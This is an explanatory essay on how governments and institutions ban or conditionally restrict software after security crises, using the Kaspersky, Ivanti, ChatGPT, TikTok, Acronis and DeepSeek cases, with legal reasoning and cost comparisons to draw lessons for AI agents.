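# Software Bans After Security Crises and What They Predict for AI Agents

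## What a software ban is and how one is issued

Governments, companies and schools often ban or restrict software after a security scare, and their orders can look very different. In September 2017 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) gave civilian federal agencies 90 days to start removing antivirus software made by Kaspersky, a Russian company. The public order, CISA's *BOD 17-01*, names ten products. (CISA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, is the part of DHS that looks after federal networks.) In March 2026 state banks and government agencies in China received private notices about OpenClaw, an AI agent that works through a user's inbox and messaging apps. Some employers forbade staff to install it on office computers, while others only required them to ask first, according to unnamed people cited in a Bloomberg report carried by The Star (*China moves to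 curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies*, 2026).

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out with tools such as a browser, a file system or a command line. A mistake or a hijacking can therefore lead to a deleted file or a stolen password, whereas a chatbot without tools could only produce bad text.

### Bans, conditional restrictions and triggers

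A ban is an order that forbids people to use, buy or sell a product within an institution or country. A conditional restriction also limits use, but it specifies what must change before people may use the software again.

CISA issued a clear example of a conditional restriction on 31 January 2024, when its *Supplemental Direction V1* told civilian agencies to disconnect two Ivanti network-access products by the end of 2 February. The order also listed what an agency had to do before reconnecting a device: save its settings, reset it to its factory state, rebuild it on a supported version, reload the settings and replace every exposed certificate, key and password. The Kaspersky directive contained no such list of repairs. A rule that staff must ask before installing something, like the milder Chinese notices, is looser than either a ban or a conditional restriction, since it neither forbids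 the product nor identifies a fault.

The event that leads to a restriction is its trigger. The trigger for the Ivanti restriction was that intruders were exploiting flaws in its products to capture credentials and move deeper into agency networks, and some had found ways around the earlier fixes.

A data leak can also set off a restriction. On 20 March 2023 ChatGPT, the chatbot run by US company OpenAI, had a breach involving users' conversations and subscribers' payment information, according to AGI's *"Raccolta illecita di dati", dal Garante stop a ChatGPT* (2023). Italy's data protection authority restricted the service ten days later. That leak happened on the vendor's side, but an employee can also leak data, without any bug or attacker, by pasting a confidential document into another company's chatbot.

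The remaining trigger is new doubt about who controls the vendor, which can arise without any change to the software. In July 2026 DHS ordered civilian agencies to remove the products of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. According to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026), the department's reasons included the location of DeepSeek's servers and the power of Chinese intelligence services to access private companies' infrastructure.

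Real orders mix these reasons. DHS also cited vulnerabilities in DeepSeek's iPhone app and warned that employees' prompts could carry sensitive data to China, so all three triggers appear in one document. The main reason still matters because it determines what would count as a remedy. A vendor can patch a flaw or respond to a leak by changing how it handles data. If the objection is to the country whose laws bind the vendor, the vendor may be able to do little short of changing owners.

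### Who can restrict software, and with what power

The simplest power to ban software belongs to whoever owns the computers. An employer decides what runs on its devices and what crosses its network, and the Chinese notices did both, covering office computers and personal phones connected to the company's network. Governments have the same power as employers. On 31 January 2025, Governor Greg Abbott of Texas barred DeepSeek and other AI applications with Chinese ties from state-issued devices, the first such ban by a US state, according to Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025). This power normally covers only the employer's own devices and network. One of Bloomberg's sources described an OpenClaw ban that extended to the families of military personnel, which is further than most employers could go.

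A cybersecurity agency may have authority over other agencies' systems, as CISA does through two kinds of order. An emergency directive responds to an urgent threat, often with a deadline of days, and the statute lets CISA order an agency to take "any lawful action" with its information systems to protect them. A binding operational directive is a standing order with longer deadlines. The law, which DHS quoted in the Federal Register (2017), defines it as "a compulsory direction to an agency" and allows one for a known or reasonably suspected threat, vulnerability or risk. Neither applies to national security systems, the listed systems of the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, or the general public. Elsewhere, a cybersecurity agency may only give advice. China's national response team publicly advised against OpenClaw on work devices, as heise's *AI bot hype in China* reported,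 and the binding orders to staff came through their own institutions.

US law also provides for exclusion and removal orders against suspect suppliers. Under a 2018 supply-chain law, a council of federal agencies reviews the evidence and recommends action. The secretaries of defense and homeland security and the director of national intelligence can then turn the recommendation into an order, as the law firm Morgan Lewis explains in *FASC Issues First FASCSA Exclusion Order* (2025). The order bars agencies from buying a company's products and requires them to remove any they already have. The first, in 2025, kept the software company Acronis out of contracts involving the intelligence community. The DeepSeek order of July 2026 applied the same law to civilian agencies. Under the rule in the online federal code, eCFR, such orders bind federal agencies and their contractors but not other private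 organisations.

Legislatures can go further by banning a product by name in a statute. Congress has done so repeatedly, and DHS's *FAR Class Deviation (Number 25-23) for FAR Part 40* lists laws against Kaspersky software, TikTok, and certain Chinese telecommunications and surveillance equipment. These laws work mainly through government purchasing, but they can also restrict what private firms use themselves. A company that bids for a federal contract must declare that it will not supply the listed telecommunications equipment to the government and does not use that equipment itself. Regulators have proposed sorting the bans partly by this distinction. LexBlog's *Proposed FAR Part 40 Rule* (2026) describes one category for products that a contractor may not provide or use in performing a contract and another for products that are prohibited whether or not the contract involves them.

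A ban on sale is even broader, because it also covers households and firms that have no dealings with the state. The US Commerce Department imposed one on Kaspersky in 2024 under the executive branch's trade powers. That ban had none of the exceptions in the 2017 directive.

A data protection authority can restrict how a company processes personal data. On 30 March 2023, Italy's authority used Article 58(2)(f) of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, to order OpenAI to temporarily stop processing the data of people in Italy through ChatGPT, pending an investigation. *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation* (Liguori and Foco, 2023) lists the alleged infringements, including the lack of a legal basis for training on personal data and the lack of any age check. The authority gave no instruction to Italian users. OpenAI blocked them in response to the order, so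 this route depends on a vendor that can be found and has reason to comply. The authority later offered to suspend the limit if OpenAI met a list of demands by 30 April (Garante privacy, *ChatGPT*), so this is also a conditional restriction.

An app store can remove an app from its catalogue, and a network operator can block traffic to the app's servers, either under their own rules or because a government has told them to. Delisting stops new downloads but leaves installed copies running, and a traffic block does little against a program that can run without contacting them.

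### How an institution carries out a ban

The most detailed public instructions concern TikTok. Congress banned the app from federal devices in December 2022 and left the White House budget office, OMB, to decide how to enforce the ban. OMB's *"No TikTok on Government Devices" Implementation Guidance* (2023) gave agencies 30 days to find the app on their equipment, remove it, prevent anyone from reinstalling it and block internet traffic to it. Agencies had 90 days to remove it from existing contracts and 120 days to add the ban to new solicitations.

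An inventory comes first because an institution cannot remove software it has not found, and the inventory is only as good as the institution's knowledge of its own machines. In the Kaspersky case, DHS asked agencies how many devices were affected and how they had counted them. Institutions usually block installation with a central management tool that prevents certain programs from being installed. The details vary with the operating system; Microsoft published a guide to the TikTok rules for Windows, with separate notes for iPhones and iPads. Blocking traffic prevents uses that deletion does not, such as an employee opening the same service in a web browser.

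Even a well-resourced agency can apply a ban incompletely. The US tax agency had always blocked TikTok on its computers, and it cut off access on 6,300 mobile devices in October 2022, before the law required it. But its inspector general, TIGTA (2024), found that as of August 2023 the criminal investigation division had neither blocked the app on staff computers and phones nor requested the exception it needed to keep access.

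Revoking accounts and keys matters most when an attack triggers the ban. Taking a compromised device off the network does not help much if the intruder has already copied the passwords stored on it. CISA therefore told agencies to assume that accounts linked to the Ivanti products had been compromised. By 1 March 2024, agencies had to reset the passwords of on-site accounts twice and cancel the tickets and tokens that keep users logged in. The same precaution applies to any software that holds its users' logins.

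Removing a single app is often easy, but removal gets harder when the product is built into other products. DHS's 2017 Kaspersky directive excluded Kaspersky code embedded in other companies' software, but its 2026 DeepSeek order included third-party services built on DeepSeek's technology. DeepSeek's R1 model is open-source, so an agency may be running something derived from it under another supplier's name. *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* (Udinmwen, 2026) singles out the difficulty of tracking such products.

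Most of these orders also allow exceptions. OMB let agencies keep TikTok for law enforcement, national security and security research, but only for specific programs and for up to a year at a time. Under the DeepSeek order, an agency has 60 days to request an exception and must offer a "compelling justification", which CISA accepts or rejects. The drone rules in the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Part 40* (2026) are more permissive, with standing exemptions for several departments, an exception for fighting wildfires and case-by-case waivers.

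### Speed, scope, duration and effect

Four measures make it possible to compare restrictions as different as these.

Speed is the number of days from the trigger to the order, and from the order to its deadline. In Italy the first interval was ten days and the second was zero, since the limit applied as soon as OpenAI received the order. The Ivanti order of 31 January allowed two days. Speed is much harder to measure when the trigger is doubt about control, because doubt builds up and has no single date. Texas acted against DeepSeek almost eighteen months before DHS did, on much the same worry. The date of the order can also be unclear. DHS dated its DeepSeek order 24 July 2026 and required removal "immediately", but the Federal Register notice appeared only on 20 October, so anyone outside government who counted from the notice would be nearly three months off.

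An order's scope is the set of people, devices and products it covers. The TikTok rules applied to agencies' own equipment and to contractors' equipment when the contract required its use to a significant extent, but not to equipment a contractor had acquired incidentally. The DeepSeek order covers third-party products but not employees' private use. An order can therefore be broad in one respect and narrow in another, and readers can seldom tell which from the word "ban" in a headline.

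Duration is the time until the restriction ends, if it ends. CISA's Ivanti order was set to lapse once every affected agency had completed the required steps. The Acronis order is indefinite. The TikTok guidance lasted nearly three and a half years, until OMB's *Rescission of M-23-13* (2026) withdrew it in August 2026. OMB attributed the withdrawal to a Justice Department legal opinion that the app no longer fell under the 2022 law, and did not mention any security repair.

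Effect is the change in total risk, and it is the hardest of the four to observe. Before the order, the software posed some risk, B. Some people will switch to a substitute, approved or not, which has its own risk, S. Others will keep using the banned product where the institution cannot see them, which security staff call shadow IT or, for AI tools, shadow AI. This hidden use carries a risk, H. The change in total risk is S + H − B, so the ban makes things safer only if this change is negative.

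A ban can remove a tool from every office machine while removing much less of the risk. Suppose, as an invented example, that 1,000 employees use a tool and each adds one unit of risk. After a ban, 200 stop, 600 switch to a substitute half as risky, and 200 continue on private devices, where the lack of monitoring doubles the risk. The tool no longer appears in the inventory of office machines, but the total risk has fallen only from 1,000 units to 700. If the substitute were as risky as the original, the total would still be 1,000.

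Agencies report figures that are easy to collect, such as the number of products found, devices affected and exceptions granted. DHS asked for a little more in 2017, when it required agencies to list the security controls that removing Kaspersky would weaken and the replacements they were considering. This was a rough attempt to estimate S, but DHS did not ask anyone to estimate H.

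## The case for removing the software outright

Some officials and judges hold that an institution should remove software with deep access to its computers if the vendor answers to a government the institution distrusts, even when nobody has found a fault in the software. An inspection can show how the program behaves today, but not what the vendor will do under government pressure next year. A patch can fix a flaw but can't remove that pressure. An institution that waits for proof of harm may get it only after losing its data.

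The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) made the case for removing Kaspersky software in 2017. In *Implementation of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) Binding Operational Directive*, Jeanette Manfra (2017), the department's assistant secretary for cybersecurity, told Congress that certain Kaspersky officials had ties to Russian intelligence. She added that Russian law lets intelligence agencies compel the company's help and intercept traffic on Russian networks, and that antivirus programs have broad access to files and elevated privileges that an attacker can exploit. She said that choosing an antivirus product is a decision "ultimately based in trust", and DHS did not trust Kaspersky enough.

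DHS objected to the combination of the software's access and a government that could use it. Any antivirus program has to open files to scan them and needs enough authority to stop or delete other programs, so access alone would be a reason to remove every antivirus product, and many companies employ former officials.

On this view, Kaspersky's software could be a risk even if the company was honest. Judge David Tatel (2018), in *Kaspersky Lab, Inc. v. United States Department of Homeland Security*, cites an expert who told a House subcommittee that Russian surveillance law could expose federal computers without any "willful complicity or collaboration" by the company. The founder, Eugene Kaspersky, offered to let the US government review his source code. A review could have confirmed that one version contained no back door, but it would not have covered the frequent updates that antivirus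 programs receive or the traffic between customers' machines and the company's servers.

The argument for removal is a comparison of expected costs. Let p be the probability that a hostile state exploits the product, L the loss if it does, and C the cost of removal, including any extra risk from the replacement. Removal is worthwhile when p × L is greater than C. In an invented example, p is 1 in 200, L is $2 billion and C is $3 million. The expected loss is $10 million, so the agency should remove the product even though there is a 99.5% chance that no hostile state would have exploited it.

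This reasoning suits antivirus software because several companies sell comparable products, which keeps C low. The argument is weakest in its estimate of p. An intruder working through an antivirus program would be hard to detect, so a clean record is poor evidence of safety. Supporters of removal treat this as a reason not to wait. But it also means the vendor can do almost nothing to lower p, and the estimate ends up depending on a judgement about the vendor's government.

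### How US agencies removed Kaspersky

Concern about Kaspersky grew in Washington in early 2017, and the company came up in at least five congressional committee hearings between March and July. At one of them, Senator Marco Rubio asked the heads of six intelligence agencies whether they would install its software on their own computers, and all six said no. In July the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs the catalogues that agencies buy from, took Kaspersky off its lists of approved vendors. This made new purchases harder but did not remove the copies that agencies already had.

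On 13 September 2017, Elaine Duke, the acting secretary of homeland security, signed the directive to remove Kaspersky products. Agencies had 30 days (until 13 October) to find the products on their systems, 60 days (until 12 November) to plan how to remove them, and 90 days (until 12 December) to start removing them. Before that last deadline, DHS could change its mind in response to new information. Kaspersky had about two months to answer the department's concerns, and its answer arrived on 10 November.

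Ninety days is a long time to leave Kaspersky software in place when a hostile state might use it at any moment; the 2024 Ivanti order allowed two days. DHS accepted a slower removal so that the company could have a hearing, partly because it expected a lawsuit. According to Nextgov's *DHS finds Kaspersky software at 15 percent of agencies*, Manfra told lawmakers she wanted the department to be able to address any concerns a judge might have.

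Congress passed its own ban before DHS made its directive final. Section 1634 of the annual defence bill, which the House passed on 14 November and the Senate on 16 November, banned Kaspersky by name. The president signed the bill in mid-December, a few days after the directive became final. From 1 October 2018, no part of the federal government could use any hardware, software or services that Kaspersky had developed or provided "in whole or in part".

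The statute covered all Kaspersky products and services, while the directive had covered only those sold under the Kaspersky brand. The statute also applied to national security systems, which the directive had left out. It had no end date and set no conditions for the company to regain the government's business. That fits the argument for removal, since a condition is useful only if someone can check that the vendor has met it.

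### Why the court called the law preventive

Kaspersky sued over the directive in December 2017 and over the statute in February 2018. It argued that the statute violated the US Constitution's ban on bills of attainder, which are laws that punish a named person or group without a trial. The government conceded that section 1634 singled out Kaspersky, so the remaining question was whether losing the government's business was a punishment.

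The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled for the government on 30 November 2018. It gave most weight to the functional test, under which a court asks whether the burden reasonably serves some purpose other than punishment. A burden far out of proportion to its stated purpose suggests that the purpose is a cover. Here the purpose was to protect federal networks, and the burden was losing the federal government as a customer, while everyone else could still buy from Kaspersky. Judge David Tatel found the response balanced, given the possible damage and a "not insignificant probability" that it would occur. He wrote that Congress did not have to "wait patiently for those threats to cause empirically provable consequences", and called the law "prophylactic, not punitive".

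Kaspersky argued that Congress had milder options. It could have given the law an expiry date, let agencies keep the products if the company left Russia, or relied on debarment, the ordinary procedure for barring a contractor. Tatel replied that debarment stops only future contracts. Agencies would have kept the copies they had already bought, and other contractors could still have used Kaspersky products in some of their federal work. An expiry date would have protected the networks less well, and requiring the company to leave Russia would only have replaced one burden with another.

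The company also objected that Congress had singled it out when many security firms do business in Russia. The court answered that Congress may deal with the most urgent threat first, and that the experts who testified had raised the alarm about Kaspersky, not the others. The court also found that the law did not resemble historical punishments such as banishment or a bar on entering a profession, and Tatel compared it to a customer taking its business elsewhere.

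No judge in the case decided whether DHS had assessed Kaspersky correctly. The question before them was whether the company's complaint could go forward, and they used the hearing records only to establish what Congress had heard, without ruling on whether it was true. They did not rule on the merits of the DHS directive, because striking it down would have left the broader statute in force. The reasoning also relies partly on the fact that the government was restricting only its own purchases, so it gives less support to a ban on sales to the public like the one the Commerce Department imposed in 2024.

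### What the agencies found

Manfra reported the first results to a House subcommittee on 14 November 2017, the day the House passed the ban. By then 96 of 102 agencies had complied with the directive's reporting step, and about 15% of those, or roughly 14 agencies, had found Kaspersky software on their networks. The six that had not reported were very small and lacked the staff, and DHS was helping them.

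Most of the agencies that found the software had not set out to buy it. It had usually come preinstalled on computers they bought in bulk, and Manfra said buyers "weren't necessarily aware" of it. This supports the court's point about debarment, because a rule against choosing Kaspersky would have had little effect on copies that agencies had never chosen, while an order to search every machine could find them.

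When a congressman pressed her on whether the products had led to a breach, Manfra said that DHS did "not currently have conclusive evidence that networks have been breached". The closest thing to evidence was an October 2017 *Wall Street Journal* report that hackers had used Kaspersky's antivirus program to steal hacking tools from the National Security Agency (NSA). Manfra said she knew of the story and referred lawmakers to the NSA. The government neither confirmed nor denied the report.

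The Register's *US Homeland Security says hardly any Kaspersky software left on federal networks* took the 15% as a sign that little of the software remained and that officials had exaggerated the danger. But agencies did not have to start removing anything until December, so the figure better reflects what they found than what removal achieved. A low count could mean that few agencies had ever used the product, that some had quietly dropped it after the GSA delisting in July, or that agencies had searched badly. The search also did not cover Kaspersky code inside other companies' products. Readers could tell these explanations apart only if DHS had also published the number of affected devices before and after the order and the number of machines that agencies had been able to search.

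If the problem was small, removing the software brought little benefit but also cost little, so the low count does not show that the ban was a mistake. It does weaken any claim that the directive removed a large danger, because a few preinstalled copies at about 14 agencies created only modest exposure, unless one of them was on a very sensitive network.

### How exclusion and removal orders work

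Removing Kaspersky's software had taken a directive and then a special act of Congress. On 21 December 2018, three weeks after the court ruling, the president signed the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, which gave agencies a general procedure for removing any supplier's software without asking Congress to name the supplier.

A senior OMB official chairs the council that recommends these orders, and its members come from GSA, DHS, the Justice, Defense and Commerce departments, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, according to the final rule in the Federal Register. The supplier receives a notice stating the grounds.

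In the orders made public so far, the director of national intelligence has acted for the intelligence agencies and the secretary of homeland security for the civilian ones. A company that receives notice of an exclusion has 60 days to ask the D.C. Circuit to review it (Hickey 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*).

Contractors have their own duties, according to Morgan Lewis. They must check SAM.gov, the government's contracting website, for new orders at least every three months. If an order might affect them, they must make a "reasonable inquiry" into whether they supplied the banned product or used it in federal work. A contractor that finds it did must report this within three business days, then submit a fuller report on what it is doing about the problem within ten business days after that.

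### The Acronis order

The government announced no orders for almost two years after contractors became subject to these rules, according to The National Law Review. The first order concerned Acronis, a Swiss company that sells backup and security software. Mayer Brown's *DNI Issues First FASCSA Exclusion and Removal Order Against Acronis AG* (2025) explains that the order barred new purchases and required intelligence agencies to remove existing copies, even from the systems that hold the most closely guarded intelligence. GSA also removed Acronis products from its online store for all agencies. Contractors may not supply Acronis products to agencies under the order, or to any other agency that chooses to adopt it, according to Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025).

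The order took effect on 11 July 2025, but the public entry dates from 15 September, so a contractor checking the website during those 66 days would not have found it. Crowell & Moring's *Off the Supply Chain* reproduces the entry, which attributes the order to information in the notice sent to Acronis and refers readers to an announcement on a classified network.

Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the case against Acronis resembles the one against Kaspersky. Backup software has comparable access, since it copies everything it protects. But Switzerland is not an obvious source of the kind of pressure DHS saw in Russia, so the secret grounds presumably concern something else. Secrecy may be necessary to protect intelligence sources, but it leaves the court as the only outside check, and only if the company sues.

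### The DeepSeek order

Unlike the Acronis order, the DeepSeek order states its grounds publicly. It is dated 24 July 2026, though some reports give 26 June. The Federal Register notice includes the signed order, numbered 2026-01, as an appendix, and both Bot Mutiny and EconoTimes' *DHS Order Extends DeepSeek Restrictions to Third-Party Products* (2026) give 24 July as the release date printed there. *US orders civilian federal agencies to remove DeepSeek from their systems* (Stan, 2026) cites Bloomberg for the same date.

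Agencies had 60 days to request exceptions. Counted from 24 July, that window ended on 22 September, four weeks before the notice appeared, and the notice contains no other rule for counting it. Agencies presumably received the order directly, but contractors, whom it also affects, could not have learned of it from the Federal Register until October.

The order, signed by Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin, removes DeepSeek from existing systems, approved product lists and government shopping sites. Agencies can seek an exception by citing the effect on a mission-critical function or the national interest, and can propose other ways to reduce the risk. Until removal is complete, DHS encourages agencies to monitor their traffic, log activity and control data leaving their networks. As with Kaspersky in 2017, private businesses and individuals may still use the product, The Korea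 Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026) notes. In June, the White House had held off on adding the company to a trade blacklist.

DHS drew its evidence from public documents, including DeepSeek's privacy policy, a House committee report and a security firm's analysis of the iPhone app, so outsiders can check each of its reasons. Whether those reasons apply depends largely on who runs the model. People can use DeepSeek through the company's app or website, but the company has also released models for anyone to download, so a US firm or an agency can run a copy on its own servers.

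| Ground that DHS cited | DeepSeek's own app or website | A copy on US servers | A US company's hosted chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese authorities can reach the servers | Yes | No | No |
| Signing up collects personal data and may track the user | Yes | Depends on the host | Usually |
| Prompts can carry sensitive data out of the agency | Yes, to China | Only if an outside firm runs the copy | Yes, to the company |
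| The iPhone app has critical vulnerabilities | Yes | No | Depends on the app |
| The model may contain malware or other flaws | Possible | Possible | Possible |

Several of these risks are common to any hosted chatbot, but DeepSeek differs in which government can demand the data. DHS's wording reflects this difference. Its passage on personal data, quoted in *US bans DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* (Woollacott, 2026), begins "For DeepSeek-hosted instances of their models". Supporters of removal can reply that the data's destination is what matters, since a US agency has legal and contractual remedies against a US company and none worth much against the Chinese state. This reply is serious, but it brings the argument close to the charge that nationality decides these cases.

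The vulnerabilities in the iPhone app do not justify removing it permanently, because an agency could instead ban it until DeepSeek fixed them.

### Products built on DeepSeek's models

The order's coverage of other companies' products is harder to justify on the same grounds. When such a product runs a copy of the model on US servers, most of the grounds in the table no longer apply, and the main one left is that the model itself may contain malware or hidden flaws. In one way this is a stronger version of the Kaspersky argument, because a model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers, called weights, that nobody can read the way a programmer reads source code. A review that finds nothing wrong with a model is therefore weaker evidence that it is safe than a similar review of an antivirus program would be.

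The argument is weaker in another respect, because downloaded weights are a fixed file, whereas Kaspersky's program kept a live connection to its maker, which could change it at any time. An agency can run the weights on a machine with no internet connection, and DeepSeek cannot alter that copy afterwards, whatever pressure it comes under. The remaining danger is a problem already in the file when it was downloaded, and DHS stated only that the models "may contain" such problems. An agency with an isolated copy would have a reasonable case for an exception. If CISA grants exceptions on those terms, the order will work more like a conditional restriction for self-hosted models.

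The order's scope is also unclear. It applies to products and services "developed using DeepSeek implementations", which Woollacott takes to mean any technology built with the aid of DeepSeek's models. On that reading, it could cover a program that contains no DeepSeek model but whose programmers used one to write some of the code. An agency can search its computers for a DeepSeek app and, with more effort, ask suppliers which models their products run on, but it has almost no way to find out which chatbot a supplier's programmers used. An agency could therefore hope to enforce only the narrower reading, under which the ban covers products that run a DeepSeek model.

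The order's timing doesn't fit well with the argument that waiting for proof is too dangerous. A Pentagon technology agency blocked DeepSeek's chatbot in January 2025. Two members of Congress introduced a bill to ban it from government devices on 7 February, as Inside Global Tech reported, and in December 2025 Congress passed a law against its use in the intelligence agencies' national security systems. If waiting for proof is too dangerous, the government should not have waited until July 2026 to act on grounds it already had. A possible defence is that the Navy, the Commerce Department and others had already banned DeepSeek from work devices, so the order only filled the remaining gaps. If so, the order also removed less risk than its scope suggests.

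### When distrust is enough

The argument against Kaspersky applied only to vendors that a hostile state could secretly compel. In March 2026 the Pentagon used the same 2018 law to declare Anthropic, a US AI company, a supply-chain risk after a dispute over how the military would use its Claude chatbot. Anthropic petitioned the D.C. Circuit on 9 March. At a hearing in May, two of the three judges suggested that the unpredictability of AI tools and the government's lack of trust in the vendor could be enough to justify the designation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). The court later ruled for the department, and Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* describes its reading of the law as broad.

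Part of the older argument carries over. A company that hosts a model can change it or refuse some requests, and its customers cannot inspect the model well enough to know in advance what it will do. But the dispute with Anthropic was public, and no foreign government was behind the company. If distrust alone is enough to justify removal, an agency no longer has to explain why one vendor is more dangerous than its competitors. DHS had to explain that about Kaspersky in 2017, and the court relied on the explanation in answering Kaspersky's complaint that it had been singled out.

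## The case for restricting software until it is fixed

Most security crises start with a fault in the software that somebody can usually repair. Supporters of temporary restrictions therefore want an institution to cut off the faulty software at once, name the repair it requires, and restore access once the vendor has made it. Italy took roughly this approach to ChatGPT in 2023, when it offered to suspend its restriction in return for a list of changes. The approach would not have worked for Kaspersky, because the US government objected to the power of the Russian state, which no patch could change.

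The expected-cost comparison that supports removing Kaspersky also supports ending a restriction once a repair lowers the risk enough. With the invented figures from that comparison, an agency should pay $3 million to avoid an expected loss of $10 million. If a repair cuts the chance of a successful attack from 1 in 200 to 1 in 2,000, the expected loss drops to $1 million and the agency is better off reconnecting.

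Unlike a permanent ban, a restriction that ends when the software is fixed also gives the vendor a reason to pay for the repair, because the vendor loses sales while the restriction lasts and can win its customers back by fixing the product.

Both parts can fail. The figure of 1 in 2,000 has to cover flaws that nobody has found yet, and a patch for one flaw is weak evidence about the others. A vendor may also fix the fault for reasons unrelated to the restriction, in which case the restriction would have protected users in the meantime but would not have caused the fix.

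### How CISA came to disconnect Ivanti's products

Ivanti's Connect Secure is a VPN gateway, a device at the edge of an organisation's network that checks remote staff's logins and lets them in. Policy Secure, a companion product, controls access inside the network. In early December 2023 the security firm Volexity noticed intruders using Connect Secure to get into a customer's network, and on 10 January 2024 Ivanti disclosed two flaws. One let an attacker skip the login check, and the other let a logged-in administrator run any command on the device. Together they let an attacker take over the device from anywhere on the internet.

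Ivanti had no patch ready, so it offered a settings file that blocked the attack but disabled or degraded some management features. CISA's *ED 24-01* (2024), issued on 19 January, gave civilian agencies until the end of 22 January to load the file and then run Ivanti's Integrity Checker Tool, which looks for altered files on the device. An agency had to take a device off its network only if it found signs of a break-in. Once Ivanti released a patch, agencies would have 48 hours to install it.

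This lighter restriction lasted twelve days. Attackers found ways around the settings file and learned to hide from the checker, and on 31 January CISA ordered agencies to disconnect every copy of both products by the end of 2 February, whether or not they had found anything wrong. If the checker can miss a break-in, an agency cannot tell which of its devices are clean, so disconnecting only the suspicious ones is not enough.

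The cloud security researcher Scott Piper called it "unprecedented" to order agencies to disconnect the products at such short notice instead of patching them, according to Dark Reading's *CISA Orders Ivanti VPN Appliances Disconnected* (2024). The order applied to 102 agencies, but Government Executive's *Agencies must disconnect all exposed Ivanti products by Friday, cyber officials say* (2024) reported that officials had identified about 15 as users of the products.

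### The conditions for reconnecting

The conditions matched Ivanti's belief that the intruders had probably copied each device's settings, including its private certificates, and left behind a web shell, a hidden program that accepts commands over the web. A patch alone would have closed the original way in but left the intruders with a second one.

| Required step | Danger it addressed | Weakness |
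|---|---|---|
| Factory reset and rebuild | Web shells and other files left on the device | A skilled intruder might survive the reset |
| Upgrade to a supported version | The flaws known at the end of January | Ivanti reported another flaw in those versions on 8 February |
| New certificates, keys and device passwords | Copies that the intruder had taken | A second break-in would expose the new ones |
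| Two password resets for linked accounts, and cancelled login tickets and tokens | Stolen logins that work without the device | Agencies had until 1 March, so some stolen logins might have worked for another month |

The upgrade ran into trouble almost immediately. The flaw that Ivanti reported on 8 February let an attacker reach restricted parts of the device without logging in. It affected all five of the versions that Dark Reading had listed a week earlier as the ones agencies had to install. CISA gave agencies that had already reconnected until the end of 12 February to install another update. Cloud companies that held federal information had to follow the same steps, and FedRAMP's *Supplemental Direction v2* (2024) asked them to report by 14 February. (FedRAMP is the federal programme that vets cloud services.)

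The factory reset was also less reliable than it had looked. In *Supplemental Direction V2*, issued on 9 February, CISA told network defenders to assume that a sophisticated intruder could survive a reset and stay dormant for any length of time. It still kept the reset as a condition for reconnecting. Agencies with no plans to reconnect had nothing more to do, which gave them an easy way to drop the products for good.

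On 29 February CISA, the FBI and agencies from Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand published the evidence in *Threat Actors Exploit Multiple Vulnerabilities in Ivanti Connect Secure*. CISA's researchers had attacked a copy of the software on a closed test network. They obtained a domain administrator's password in readable form, got past the checker and kept full control of the device through resets and upgrades. The test showed only that an attacker could do this, but CISA's investigators had also found web shells on real devices that the checker had passed as clean. Within a month of CISA explaining how to reconnect the devices, the agencies urged all organisations to consider the risk "when determining whether to continue operating these devices".

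The same advisory suggested looking for a VPN vendor that publishes a list of the software components in its product, lets customers restore a device from trusted media, and tells them clearly when support for each version will end. These criteria deal with how a company builds and maintains its product, which matters more for the next flaw than any single patch does. CISA didn't make any of them a condition for reconnecting.

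### What happened to CISA's own systems

CISA used Ivanti products too, and intruders broke into two of its systems. The Record's *CISA forced to take two systems offline last month after Ivanti compromise* placed the breach in February 2024, but CISA later dated the main intrusion to 23–26 January, before it had ordered anyone to disconnect all their Ivanti devices.

One of the systems was the Chemical Security Assessment Tool, which held security plans for chemical plants and personal details of people the government had vetted to work there. It held records on 506,191 people. The intruder installed a web shell on the Ivanti device connected to the tool and used the shell several times over two days. The other system was CISA Gateway, a portal for information about critical infrastructure.

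CISA told Senator Charles Grassley that it had "rapidly complied" with its own 19 January directive on both systems, in a reply he attached to a follow-up letter, Grassley (2025). According to CISA's executive director, Brandon Wales, cited by SC Media, the intruder got past Ivanti's settings file and the checker. CISA learned of the break-ins from a security researcher and a vendor. It took the chemical security tool offline on 26 January, five days before it ordered all other agencies to disconnect. CISA's own breach may well have prompted that order, though the order mentions only threat actors in general. Either way, the breach is good evidence that the milder restriction was too weak.

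The damage is still uncertain. CISA (2024) told chemical companies in June that it had found no evidence of data theft and that the data was encrypted. But the Department of Homeland Security had told Congress in April that CISA could not disprove theft "with a high degree of confidence", because the "antiquated" tool limited what investigators could see. The system also held copies of the encryption keys, although CISA believed the intruder could not have seen them.

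CISA chose to get rid of its Ivanti devices. BeyondMachines' *CISA reports a breach of their Chemical Security Assessment Tool* (2024) quotes a spokesperson as saying the agency had responded by "accelerating the decommission" of them. The word "accelerating" suggests that CISA already planned to retire them.

There seems to be no public count of how many agencies reconnected or whether intruders got in again. CISA had to report on agencies' progress by 1 June 2024, but only to four senior officials. The best available evidence comes from journalism. The abstract of Bloomberg's *Private Equity Debt Left a Leading VPN Open to Chinese Hackers* (2026) says that many clients, including major US agencies and banks, have since removed Ivanti products because of repeated flaws and breaches. If so, many customers stopped using the products permanently without anyone ordering a ban, although CISA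 had designed its restriction to be temporary.

### The attacks in 2025 and 2026

Attackers had targeted the same product before Ivanti sold it under its current name. CISA's *Exploitation of Pulse Connect Secure Vulnerabilities* (2021) describes intruders who placed web shells on the devices and kept their access through later patches. So by 2024 there was already reason to doubt that patching would solve the problem for long.

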